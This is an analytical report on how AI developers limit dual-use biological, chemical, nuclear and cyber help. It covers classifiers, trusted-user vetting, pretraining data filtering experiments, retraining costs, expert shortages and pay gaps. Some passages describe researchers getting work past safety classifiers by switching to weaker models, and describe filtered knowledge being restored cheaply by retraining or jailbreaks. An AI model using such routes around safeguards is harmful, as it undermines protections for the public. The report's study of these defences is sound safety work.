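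The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers on stronger models would have blocked the work. Anthropic counts this as a success, since neither model can do biology at an expert's level. That seems fair, although it depends on Anthropic's own estimate of how little the models helped.

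The other three cases are harder for the company. The classifiers worked as designed, but Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from recreating known weapons, and these users were professionals working on medicines, novel molecules or ways to weaken a virus. The venom project sought new painkillers, but its catalogue also covered molecules that paralyse. A rule that blocked it would also block a lot of legitimate pain research. Anthropic concludes that classifiers can't separate benefit from harm in such work and that it can safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only through programmes for trusted users.

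The cases support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. They show that skilled people got dual-use help past a classifier, but not that anyone was harmed or that vetting would have identified the right people. Anthropic separately searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A programme that excluded everyone at those institutions would therefore mostly exclude ordinary scientists.

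### Security researchers need working attacks

The line is in a different place in cybersecurity, because defenders often need the same product as attackers. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real, helps persuade the software's maker to fix it, and shows whether the repair works. Vaccine developers need to grow a virus, but not to finish a weapon. An AI developer can therefore forbid the last steps towards a biological weapon with little harm to science, but banning working exploits would deprive defenders of one of their main tools. This overlap led to the argument in June 2026 over whether Amazon's researchers had obtained something dangerous from Fable or just routine defensive work.

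The same person can be both an attacker and a defender. One criminal in the threat report, apparently linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters, claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he or she had also broken into and extorted. Such payments are normally evidence of an honest researcher, and a vetting programme might well count them in an applicant's favour.

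Attackers are also much more common. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and it included only those with enough detail for a thorough analysis. With more attackers, a larger share of the classifier's flags are correct. If 10,000 of the 10 million conversations were harmful instead of 10, the first classifier would catch 9,500 of them alongside about 10,000 false alarms, so nearly half the flags would be correct and reviewers could do useful work without a second stage.

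Cyber misuse causes frequent but mostly recoverable harm, which gives developers a reason to block less and to investigate and ban more. They can learn from the attacks they miss, and defenders can repair flawed software, but nobody can undo an outbreak that way. This argument is weaker now that models can take over a hardened network for $168. OpenAI's lower detection rate for cyber than for biology suggests that cyber misuse is also harder to recognise.

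Vetting cybersecurity users is easier in one respect, because a security team can prove that it owns the network it wants to attack. This has let Anthropic expand access fairly quickly. It first gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited set of partners for defensive work, then invited about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Security teams can now apply to use advanced cyber abilities on several models, including the mid-range Claude Sonnet 5.5.

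### Who is entitled to draw the line

Developers' employees currently draw most of the line between acceptable and unacceptable uses of dual-use knowledge. They have practical advantages that nobody else can match. They know what an unreleased model can do, see how people use the released one, and can correct a mistake quickly, as Anthropic did when it rewrote Fable's biology rules within two months of launch.

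But their employer has an interest in the answer, because looser rules attract pharmaceutical customers and stricter ones protect the company from scandal. Anthropic may also come to compete with the biologists it restricts. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reports that the company's biology work now goes beyond computer evaluations. There is no evidence that Anthropic has set its limits to hold back rivals, and it loses sales whenever it blocks a drug company. However, outsiders cannot verify its motives, because they can see neither the full rules nor the traffic.

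They can't easily check the risk assessment behind the rules either. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of Anthropic's judgment on chemical and biological risk, finds that the judgment rests largely on subjective evidence. Anthropic gave outside groups a nearly final version of the model to assess some other dangers, but it has disclosed no comparable independent assessment of chemical and biological risk. If Anthropic has misjudged that risk, its rules could block too much or too little.

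Scientific institutions have much longer experience of judging hazardous research than AI developers do. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) introduced guidelines for recombinant DNA research nearly 50 years ago, and committees at research institutions help apply them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to extend the rules to all biohazards, strengthen those committees and remove unnecessary administrative requirements for low-risk work. A biosafety committee has information about the laboratory, the project and the people that a classifier lacks. A developer could accept the committee's approval as evidence in a vetting programme, much as it accepts a security team's proof that the team owns a network.

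Such committees would be poorly suited to deciding every case, though. They review planned experiments at a pace that suits experiments rather than live requests, and they belong to institutions that want the research to go ahead. They also don't cover members of the public who have no institution.

Governments have two strong claims to a role here, because they hold secret intelligence about weapons programmes and can bind every developer at once. The chikungunya platform shows why binding every developer matters, since a user refused by one company can turn to one that doesn't refuse. In *Anthropic report*, a physician's commentary on the five cases, Gounder (2026) objects that Anthropic's blocking was voluntary and that no legal guardrails back it up. She overstates the classifiers' success by describing all five cases as blocked, but their actual record strengthens her point about relying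 on them. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* makes a related case for federal help in building the capacity to anticipate dangerous biological abilities.

The hurried order against Fable and Mythos in June 2026 is a counterexample. A government could do better by publishing standards and allowing appeals, though its rules would still not bind developers in other countries.

The most defensible arrangement would probably have legislators set the minimum that every developer must refuse to help with, research institutions vouch for people and projects, and an independent body check the companies' risk assessments. Company experts would still have a great deal of power. Even if a law forbids help with making a virus more transmissible, they would have to decide whether a question about a specific mutation counts, and write the examples used to train the classifier.

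## Drawing the line in training data

A developer can also delete dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. This choice is harder to revise than a rule for live use. Anthropic loosened Fable's biology limits by retraining a classifier, whereas a developer that regrets a data filter has to train the model itself again. The filter also affects every customer, including vetted vaccine laboratories. But the protection remains if someone steals the weights, and it also covers open-weight models, which anyone can download.

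Removing too much training data is easier to correct than removing too little. If a filter was too strict, the developer can train the model further on the missing material. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) predicts that this would be much more efficient than starting again. When a filter misses something, the developer has to remove the knowledge from a trained model. Existing methods for doing so, known as unlearning, are unreliable because a little more training on the subject often brings the knowledge back.

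### From a list of papers to a filtered model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) took their forbidden category from 24,453 papers in an existing collection. Specialists had chosen these papers as a fairly harmless stand-in for bioweapons knowledge. The collection also included 66,360 general biology papers for comparison. The researchers used a language model to extract technical terms from the stand-in papers and kept 6,178 that were characteristic of them.

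A simple program then searched every document in the training data for these terms. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of them and were kept without further checks. A small classifier could check the rest. The researchers had trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents, including hazardous papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, because dangerous knowledge also appears outside journals. Even the most thorough version of the filter added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

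The last step was to train some models from scratch on filtered data and others on unfiltered data, then compare the models. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model) and learned from 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

| Filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, without seeing the other options | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
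| Keyword list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keyword list, with the classifier added in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Guessing would score about 25% on the hazardous questions. The keyword list removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a shorter final stage that contained more science. Using the classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the final stage reduced the share removed there to 4.96%. The resulting model kept nearly all its general knowledge and still did about as badly on hazardous biology. But these models were weak to begin with, so the experiment can't show how filtering would affect a model that already outperforms virologists.

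Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, ran a similar experiment at Anthropic that also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their filtered model, which they describe only as medium-sized, scored 30.8% on hazardous questions, compared with 33.7% for an unfiltered one. They found no significant loss in ordinary chemistry and biology. The filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. By the same measure, O'Brien's keyword list removed 42% on the multiple-choice test.

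Chen and colleagues' results also complicate the usual advice to have a stronger classifier re-read what a smaller one flags. When a much larger classifier did this, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. The larger classifier had done best in earlier tests, but language models had written the test documents, and the researchers suspect that real documents were too different from those.

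Rathi and Radford deleted individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. A filter like theirs can hide a phrase about salmonella and keep the rest of an article about hydroponic farming. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because models this small have too little knowledge of weapons for anyone to measure a loss. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Deleting whole documents was much less effective, producing a model that matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The token filter slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology, the closest subject they wanted to keep, and had no noticeable effect on less related subjects.

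### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Anyone with a model's weights can train it on the subject that was filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on hazardous papers, totaling about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had generally failed within several hundred steps.

This is a big improvement, but retraining on that scale is cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run costs about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the greater obstacle. The collection they used, together with its test questions and companion sets, cost over $200,000 to make, and a dangerous one would require rarer expertise. An attacker may not need such a good collection, but nobody has established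 how much worse it could be and still work.

Other experiments found much less resistance to retraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of the training data for a model with about a billion parameters. Retraining on 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, made it as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model. The figure is 3,000 times smaller than O'Brien's partly because the tests differ. A model can probably learn the style and vocabulary of medical papers long before it can answer hard questions about them.

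Glarou and Jaggi then added a second defence. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. An attacker then needed about 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as many as before. The model also became somewhat worse at biology, and its medical knowledge suffered far more.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at UK AISI, studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of prose. Scientists use these models to predict how a mutation will change a protein, among other things. The researchers trained models of up to 3 billion parameters, both with and without viral proteins in the training data. Removing these proteins made the larger models worse at predicting mutations in viral proteins and barely affected their performance on other proteins. But restoring the lost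 performance cost at most about $80, even for the largest model. An attacker would need the removed sequences to do this, and in this case they were public.

### Where the experts' category can fail

O'Brien's keyword list caught 98% of the hazardous papers in a test, but around half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The filter removed a study of blood cells from hepatitis B patients, a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, and an encyclopaedia entry on a basketball tournament cut short by COVID-19. A classifier had also checked all three, but it rejected them because the researchers had set it to reject any document with a hazard score above about 1%. At a threshold of 50%, the filter removed only 0.94% of the documents in the main stage.

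Losing the basketball page does no harm, but a model trained without thousands of papers on hepatitis could be less useful to doctors. An expert has to decide how many of those papers are worth giving up. Standard tests of general knowledge may not reveal the damage, since they include few questions about any one disease.

Missed documents are a problem too. Rathi and Radford added errors to their labels and found that even a small increase made the filter much less effective. They could compensate by deleting far more text, but this somewhat weakened the model's other abilities. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) warn that larger models learn more from each example, so a few mislabelled documents could teach them something dangerous.

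Filtering by topic could still fail even if every document were labelled correctly, because documents that are harmless on their own can together give a model capabilities that an attacker could use. Maiwald and colleagues measured part of this effect by comparing models trained with and without viral proteins. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved at predicting viral mutations by 36% as much as the unfiltered models did. That improvement came from non-viral proteins, which no virologist would have thought to remove.

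The same experiment shows that a sensible category of data to remove can match the actual risk badly. Removing viral proteins from the training data reduced the largest model's accuracy by 0.34 on the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.02 on the influenza family. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement with the laboratory's ranking of mutations. An expert who chose this filter out of fear of a flu pandemic would have gained almost nothing on this test, and would have had to run the test to learn that.

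A filter also can't control what people show the model later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology, and their filtered models did well when given a paper's abstract containing each answer. A method that disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text prevented this, but not when the researchers also retrained the model. Customers can supply missing facts by uploading a paper, and a model can find them by searching the web. A capable model could also combine several papers or explain one that a novice wouldn't understand, though someone who can find the right paper may not need much help.

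### Separate versions for trusted users

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose an alternative to giving every customer the same filtered model. Training a separate model for each kind of customer would be expensive, so they built one model with small removable modules, each of which learns mainly from one category of data. In one test, the categories were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. The developer can switch each of the four modules on or off, so a single training run yields 16 possible versions. A virology laboratory could get the virology module without the nuclear one.

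In models of up to 5 billion parameters, switching a module off worked about as well as filtering out its data. The researchers tested resistance to retraining with only about half a million tokens, so a determined attacker might do better with more. A thief who took the complete model would get all the modules unless the company stored them separately.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) keeps the dangerous knowledge in the model. Fine-tuning pairs each hazardous question with both a refusal and the dangerous answer, always putting a special marker before the answer. Customers never use the marker, so they get the refusal, but the model can still answer harmless questions on related subjects. This could suit a virologist better than a filter. However, Chen and colleagues point out that a jailbreak may bring out harmful knowledge learned behind such a marker.

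O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement that makes use of their filter's main weakness. A company could train one filtered model for everyone and give trusted customers a database of the removed papers to use with it. This would avoid a second training run, though the model might be worse at research in a field left out of its training data.

### What developers say about their own filters

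Commercial developers filter their data but publish little about it. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* report on an open-weight model released in August 2025, the company reused its CBRN filters from GPT-4o to remove hazardous biosecurity material. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a paper on the same model, reports that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets by about half. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card describes in general terms its filters for personal information and for harmful or sensitive content.

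Newer disclosures aren't necessarily better. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters for individual harms to the future. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, complained in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that companies are "incredibly secretive" about whether they do this work.

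Whatever filters OpenAI now uses, they leave a lot of virology in the training data. SecureBio tested an unreleased OpenAI model in 2026 and found that it outscored every expert who had taken the same test of dual-use virology methods. The filters may still have worked, because the test leaves out overtly hazardous material, which such filters are most likely to target.

### Grading biological data by hazard

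Some biosecurity researchers want to restrict the most dangerous data before any developer can collect it. After a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA, more than 100 researchers endorsed a call for such controls. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues took up the proposal in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, 2026). According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), they would leave most biological data open and protect only a narrow band, much as hospitals protect health records.

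*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* sorts pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to how much each type would help an AI model acquire a dangerous ability, such as designing a more transmissible virus. Each level has its own technical restrictions, and newly created data has separate rules. The levels are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name.

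These controls would address the weakness that Maiwald and colleagues found, since an attacker can't retrain a model for $80 without the missing data. They would mostly protect future data, though, because nobody can withdraw what is already on the internet. To assign a level, experts have to predict what a model would learn from data they may never have tested. The influenza result suggests that a virus's reputation is a poor guide, so the graders would need to run experiments as well as consult committees.

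*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia researcher who admires the proposal, objects that the data most useful to vaccine developers in the first weeks of a pandemic could also be the data the scheme restricts most. An emergency exemption would help if somebody had designed it beforehand and could approve users within hours.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes grading the tools instead. Riskier tools would require stricter checks on users, so a scientist could work with open data but might need approval to use a powerful design model. This can restrict a new tool even when its training data is public, but it has little effect once someone has published the weights.

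### One list for every developer

The case for permanent staff is weaker for filtering training data than for testing models or judging live requests. O'Brien and colleagues didn't need to hire biologists to define their category because other specialists had already defined it, and Chen and colleagues used questions from the same specialists to test Anthropic's models. OpenAI reused its GPT-4o filters. If keeping a category up to date took three experts four weeks each per year, ten developers working separately would need 120 weeks of expert time a year, or more than two full-time jobs, while a shared list would need 12.

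A shared list has to stay fairly private, since a precise description of the most dangerous papers would also help someone looking for them. For a similar reason, O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they had filtered out. A government institute could maintain the list and give it to developers in confidence, but a mistake in it would then affect every model at once.

Each developer would still have to check how the list works on its own data, as Anthropic's failed second classifier shows. Training data is confidential, so this is easiest for an employee who can tell a hazardous paper from a harmless one about hepatitis. The work comes in bursts before each large training run and wouldn't fill a year, so it suits someone who already maintains the company's rules for live use.

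## How few people are qualified

An expert on a misuse team needs deep knowledge of a weapons-relevant field, enough machine learning to design a good test, and the discretion to handle hazardous material. Many people meet one of these conditions, but few meet all three. A biologist who can't program may write a test that a model can pass by guessing, while an engineer who knows no biology can't tell whether a correct answer would help someone cause harm. Discretion means knowing what to leave out of a report and who should see the rest. Governments check for a similar quality before granting a security clearance.

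Nobody has counted the people who meet all three conditions. According to *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report from the Institute for Law & AI, even the US government has no complete database of its own cleared AI security specialists, and companies are reluctant to describe theirs. The report's interviewees are in a good position to know, and their impression is that people with world-class expertise in both AI and another relevant field are "exceedingly rare".

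### What employers ask for

OpenAI wants the specialist who leads its biological red-teaming to have at least eight years of technical CBRN experience, but lists experience of evaluating AI models only as "nice to have". Anthropic's *Research Engineer/Scientist, CBRN (Rad/Nuke)*, a 2025 job advertisement, calls nuclear security plus machine learning "a rare combination" and encourages nuclear experts who are keen to use machine learning to apply even if they don't meet every requirement. But the advertisement also mentions radiation sensors, investment planning for nuclear security programmes and production-quality code. Hardly anyone has worked on all of these, so qualified candidates are rare partly because the list is long.

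The US government has stricter requirements. NIST, the standards institute that CAISI belongs to, has advertised for a biologist to help lead CAISI's work on chemical and biological security. Applicants must already hold a top-secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence. They also need a year's experience evaluating AI systems for chemical and biological dangers, which they could probably get only at a developer, one of its contractors, a handful of nonprofits or a government institute. A virologist with 20 years at a university is unlikely to have the clearance or the experience.

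Job advertisements show what employers want, but not how many people are qualified. An employer may ask for more than it expects to get, and a job that sounds impossible to fill may attract ten good candidates. Advertisements also show what employers think they can teach. Anthropic and OpenAI seem willing to teach an expert about AI models, whereas CAISI wants someone who can start at once. CAISI has little room for trainees because it is small, with slightly over 20 staff when the Institute for Law & AI described it.

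### Four fields compared

The closest public counts are American, and none of them measures how many people are qualified for these teams. In biology, the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates work with dangerous pathogens and toxins, counts the people it has vetted for access. In nuclear engineering, a survey by the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education (ORISE) counts new doctorates (Nuclear News, *ORISE report focuses on nuclear engineering degrees and enrollments*, 2024). In offensive security, *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) counts university centres.

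| Field | Closest count | Why the number of qualified people differs |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 8,902 people with active vetting for dangerous pathogens and toxins (2024) | It measures access rather than expertise, and some of the agents attack only crops or livestock |
| Chemistry | No comparable figure | – |
| Nuclear | 211 new doctorates in nuclear engineering (2022) | It covers one year's graduates, few of whom will have studied weapons |
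| Offensive security | 21 of 461 academic centres certified to teach cyber operations | It counts institutions, and many hackers learn outside class |

Biology probably has the largest and most open pool. People learn to work with dangerous pathogens in ordinary research careers, and universities and other academic bodies make up 36% of the 230 organisations registered with the programme. Few people fail the vetting (18 in 2024). If 1% of the 8,902 people could also design a good test of a language model, the joint pool would be about 90, and if 5% could, about 450. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and both leave out biologists who work only on computers.

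Chemistry may have more suitable people than developers have noticed, because much of the relevant skill comes from an ordinary doctorate in, for example, organic chemistry. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that evaluations of chemical risk have had less attention than biological ones. In *An AI4Chemist's perspective on biosecurity*, a chemist who had worked for AI startups describes meeting several experts who assumed that anyone with this background must be going into biosecurity. This is one person's experience, but if the field steers chemists into biology, it will remain short of people to work on chemical risk.

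The nuclear pool is smaller and harder to enter. The 211 doctorates awarded in 2022 were the most since the survey began in 1966, but the supply of younger students is shrinking. According to ORISE's *Nuclear Engineering Enrollments and Degrees Survey*, only 454 people earned a bachelor's degree in nuclear engineering in 2022, a quarter fewer than in 2012. Universities mostly teach them about reactors and radiation. They learn about weapons in government programmes, which require a clearance and therefore citizenship. This requirement rules out a larger share of people with doctorates than of those with bachelor's degrees. In 2014, according to ORISE, foreigners earned 56 of 168 doctorates but only 30 of 581 bachelor's degrees. If foreigners also earned a third of the doctorates in 2022, about 140 went to Americans.

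Offensive security has the weakest formal training and the best public evidence of who is good. Many students learn in clubs and hacking competitions. Several firms told DeSombre Bernsen that graduates need at least another year of training before they can produce anything the firm could sell. The best people often work in international groups. None of the top 12 teams in the 2024 contest at DEF CON, the largest hacker conference, came solely from the United States, so a rule that admits only citizens excludes many people with proven skill. Some American hackers still distrust the government. But a developer needs less expert judgment per test in offensive security than in biology, because software can check whether an attack worked.

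At the start of the 2016 fiscal year, 1.36 million people held a top-secret clearance, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*. Few can have been virologists who understood language models. The Institute for Law & AI estimates that someone who starts without a clearance usually waits at least six months, and often about a year, for one that includes compartmented intelligence. Congress's auditor, GAO, considers the official figures on waiting times unreliable. The citizenship rule especially shrinks the pool of machine-learning experts, since most people with AI doctorates in the United States were born abroad. Anthropic, by contrast, tries to get visas for the people it hires. A foreign expert can therefore help a developer test its model but can't take the CAISI job that involves checking it.

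### When testers and checkers come from the same small group

A small pool also makes it harder to check anyone's work. Suppose a company's test-writer, its outside adviser and a government reviewer each have a 20% chance of overlooking a certain danger. All three will overlook it only 0.8% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 20% of the time if they all rely on one person's account of the danger. In a more realistic case, there is a 10% chance that the danger is one nobody in their circle would think of, and the rest of their mistakes are independent. All three then miss it about 10% of the time, which is half as often as a single reviewer would.

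Amazon's work on CBRN uplift shows how few experts a large study may use. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) invited more than 7,000 people to find 527 with little training. They asked these novices to plan attacks, some with an unreleased model and some with only the internet. Sixty-seven experts graded the plans: 12 chemists, 12 biologists, 11 radiological experts, 11 nuclear experts and 32 specialists in how terrorists and criminals operate. These counts add up to 78 because the radiological and nuclear panels were largely the same people.

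The novices produced about 340 radiological and nuclear plans, and at least two technical experts graded each one. If 11 people did all the grading, each graded about 62 plans, twice as many as each chemist. The radiological plans were the only ones in which the model gave what the study defines as material uplift. Amazon changed the model's training and content filters as a result, so a decision about a commercial product rested heavily on the judgment of roughly 11 people.

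Roles also overlapped among the study's authors, four of whom work for an outside firm, Nemesys Insights. Outside specialists among the authors helped define the criteria for dangerous uplift and also put their names to the finding of which fields met them. Amazon then used the same criteria to confirm that its repairs had worked. The graders didn't know which plans the model had helped with, which protects the result against favouritism but not against the criteria leaving out something important.

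The National Nuclear Security Administration tests Anthropic's models and, according to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, also helped to build the classifier that detects dangerous nuclear conversations. If the agency's specialists have misjudged which questions matter, the tests and the classifier could have the same gap. Anthropic's advertisement for a nuclear scientist asks for familiarity with the agency's programmes, and the new employee's team tests models in partnership with government laboratories, so the person hired could easily end up discussing the work with former colleagues.

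Biology has more groups, but they share material. SecureBio has helped test models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the two main experiments on filtering training data used questions from the same specialists. At OpenAI, the specialist who judges bio bounty submissions can also invite "known experts" to take part. People also move between companies. Dylan Scandinaro, for example, left Anthropic for OpenAI.

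Groups share software too. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google partly with a testing program that UK AISI wrote. Shared software is less worrying than shared judgment, because another team can mark the same answers with different software and see whether the scores change.

A small, close-knit group of experts can also seem to agree on a question that divides their field. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) cites an NTI report that found large differences among experts over how much AI adds to biological risk. If the field splits evenly on a question, a quarter of randomly chosen three-person panels will be unanimous. Recruitment through personal contacts is likely to raise that share, since people tend to recommend colleagues who think as they do.

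None of this proves that any particular assessment is wrong. Specialists who trained together may agree because the evidence is clear, and organisations that cooperate closely still reach different results, as UK AISI and OpenAI did over Astra's behaviour. A reviewer from outside the field would be more independent but might not understand the test. It is sensible to count how many independent judgments support a conclusion rather than how many reviewers signed it, because three reports that rely on the same set of questions deserve little more confidence than one.

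### Ways round the shortage

One remedy is to teach machine learning to people who are already experts in biosecurity or cybersecurity, and the job advertisements suggest that developers do this. It is probably easier than teaching virology to an engineer, who can't gain eight years of laboratory experience in a few months. Anthropic paired biosecurity experts with language model specialists in its first biology project, which suggests that experts can be useful well before they become engineers. But pairing works only once both sides understand each other, and the Institute for Law & AI warns that developing a shared technical language takes far longer than a crisis lasts.

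There is very little evidence on whether courses and fellowships increase the number of qualified people. The chemist who kept hearing about biosecurity was advised to take a course from BlueDot, which trains people to work on AI and biological risks. There seem to be no public figures on how many people who take such courses go on to design tests for a developer or a government, or how many would have done so anyway. Offensive security has a longer record of informal training, but the numbers there are small too. The US Cyber Games attract about 2,000 people to their open contest and train about 150 a year.

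Part-time advisers let several organisations share one expert. Amazon's study is good evidence that this works for grading, since 67 people assessed several hundred plans. The Institute for Law & AI wants the US government to go further and set up a reserve corps, whose members would get clearances in advance, train together and leave their usual jobs only in an emergency. This would solve the wait for clearances, but it would not create more experts, and developers would want the same people in an emergency.

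Experts' work can also be reused. For the tests in the novice study, experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question, without help from language models or colleagues. Researchers can compare every later model with those answers without taking more of the experts' time. Once models beat the experts, as they already have on some virology tests, the comparison stops being informative and someone has to write harder questions.

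AI systems can help a few experts produce a large test. The nuclear agency could not show Anthropic its secrets, and Anthropic could not hand over its users' conversations. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the company instead used example prompts from the agency to generate hundreds of artificial test cases for the classifier. But if the original prompts left out a kind of question, the generated cases may well leave it out too.

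Grading is harder to automate. Gupta and colleagues used a simple program to look for instructional and technical words in the model's conversations. It found technical instruction in 96% to 98% of cases in all four fields, so it could not distinguish between them. The human experts judged that the model's help reached an expert's level in 69% of the chemical plans but only 19% of the biological ones. A modern language model would surely grade better than a list of keywords. Gupta and colleagues suggest letting one give the first score and having people check it, but they did not try this. Developers would first have to compare its scores with those of an all-human panel, they warn, and for radiological weapons that panel might be the same 11 people.

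## The pay gap with government and nonprofits

Governments and nonprofits need many of the same biologists, nuclear specialists and hackers as AI developers, but usually pay them much less. In July 2026, Axios listed Anthropic's vacancies and concluded that talent was "flocking" to companies instead of government. If so, developers may be taking testers from the institutions that are supposed to check them. Documenting the salary gap is much easier than showing that it has drawn people away.

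### What employers advertise

The closest match is between OpenAI's biosafety red-teaming specialist and the CAISI post described in NIST's *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations*. Both lead biological tests of AI models, work with outside experts and brief senior people on the results. Anthropic's *Research Manager, Biological Safety* is more senior and runs the team that builds both the tests and the classifiers. The closest British counterpart to that job is probably the AI Security Institute's *Workstream Lead, Chem-Bio*. The institute's *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio* covers several levels of seniority.

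Other posts are looser matches. SecureBio's *NAO Head of Biosecurity Response* plans the response to early signs of a pandemic, so the salary shows what a nonprofit pays for biosecurity expertise in general. SURA's *NIST PREP Research Associate in AI for Engineering Biology* works at NIST under an academic partnership programme. NIST's *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* is a much less senior job than leading Anthropic's cyber red team. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms* (2026) has no obvious public equivalent.

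| Employer | Job | Advertised pay per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cyber red-team lead | $485,000–690,000 |
| Anthropic | Biological safety manager | $405,000–485,000 |
| OpenAI, from Axios | Biological and chemical risk researcher | $295,000–445,000 |
| Anthropic | Radiological and nuclear enforcement analyst | $245,000–285,000 |
| OpenAI | Biosafety red-teaming specialist | $158,400–320,000 |
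| NIST, for CAISI | Lead biologist | $121,785–197,200 |
| NIST, for CAISI | Agent security researcher | $121,785–197,200 |
| AI Security Institute | Virologist | £65,000–145,000 (about $85,000–189,000) |
| SecureBio | Head of biosecurity response | $130,000–170,000 |
| AI Security Institute | Chemical and biological workstream lead | £74,605–125,000 (about $97,000–163,000) |
| SURA, for NIST | Research associate, AI for engineering biology | $100,000–110,000 |

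The conversions assume $1.30 to the pound. The table doesn't cover the national laboratories, RAND or university biosecurity centres, which recruit from the same fields and may pay differently.

The size of the gap varies widely by job. The midpoint of OpenAI's salary range for its red-teaming specialist is about 50% above the midpoint for CAISI's lead biologist, but the ranges overlap, so a well-paid federal biologist could take a pay cut by moving to OpenAI. By contrast, the lowest salary for Anthropic's biological safety manager is more than twice the highest for CAISI's biologist. Anthropic's nuclear enforcement analyst also starts $47,800 above the CAISI biologist's maximum, though that job requires only a relevant undergraduate degree or equivalent experience, plus a background in policing a large platform.

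The federal pay ceiling limits CAISI's salary ranges. NIST (2025) advertised an AI evaluation post at CAISI for up to $195,200. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank that has costed CAISI's work, this was the most that GS-15, the highest grade on the ordinary federal scale, paid in Washington that year. The $197,200 in the 2026 advertisements is presumably the same ceiling after a small annual rise.

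UK AISI pays more than its own salary scale allows by adding a "technical allowance". At its highest advertised level, staff get a base salary of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395, for a total of £145,000. The government also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension, or about £21,600 a year at that level. Its *Misuse Red Team* advertisement lists the same pay for the engineers who attack developers' safeguards, so virologists don't earn less than programmers. But the best-paid member of either team earns less than half the minimum for Anthropic's biological safety manager.

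### Four years, with and without shares

Developers offer more than salary. In its advertisement for the red-teaming specialist, OpenAI promises equity, a stake in the company, but doesn't give an amount. Anthropic mentions equity only when describing a program that matches employees' donations of it.

For illustration, suppose each company grants a new employee shares worth $400,000, and the employee comes to own a quarter of them at the end of each year. The table uses the middle of each salary range and ignores tax, pensions and pay rises.

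| Job | Salary over four years | Total if the shares keep their value | Total if the shares double |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, head of biosecurity response | $600,000 | – | – |
| CAISI, lead biologist | $638,000 | – | – |
| OpenAI, red-teaming specialist | $957,000 | $1,357,000 | $1,757,000 |
| Anthropic, biological safety manager | $1,780,000 | $2,180,000 | $2,580,000 |

Over the four years, the OpenAI specialist earns about $319,000 more in salary than the CAISI biologist. That is also the total gap if the shares become worthless, but if they double, the gap is more than $1.1 million. For a job like this one, the gap therefore depends more on the shares than on the salary, and comparing advertised pay can badly understate it.

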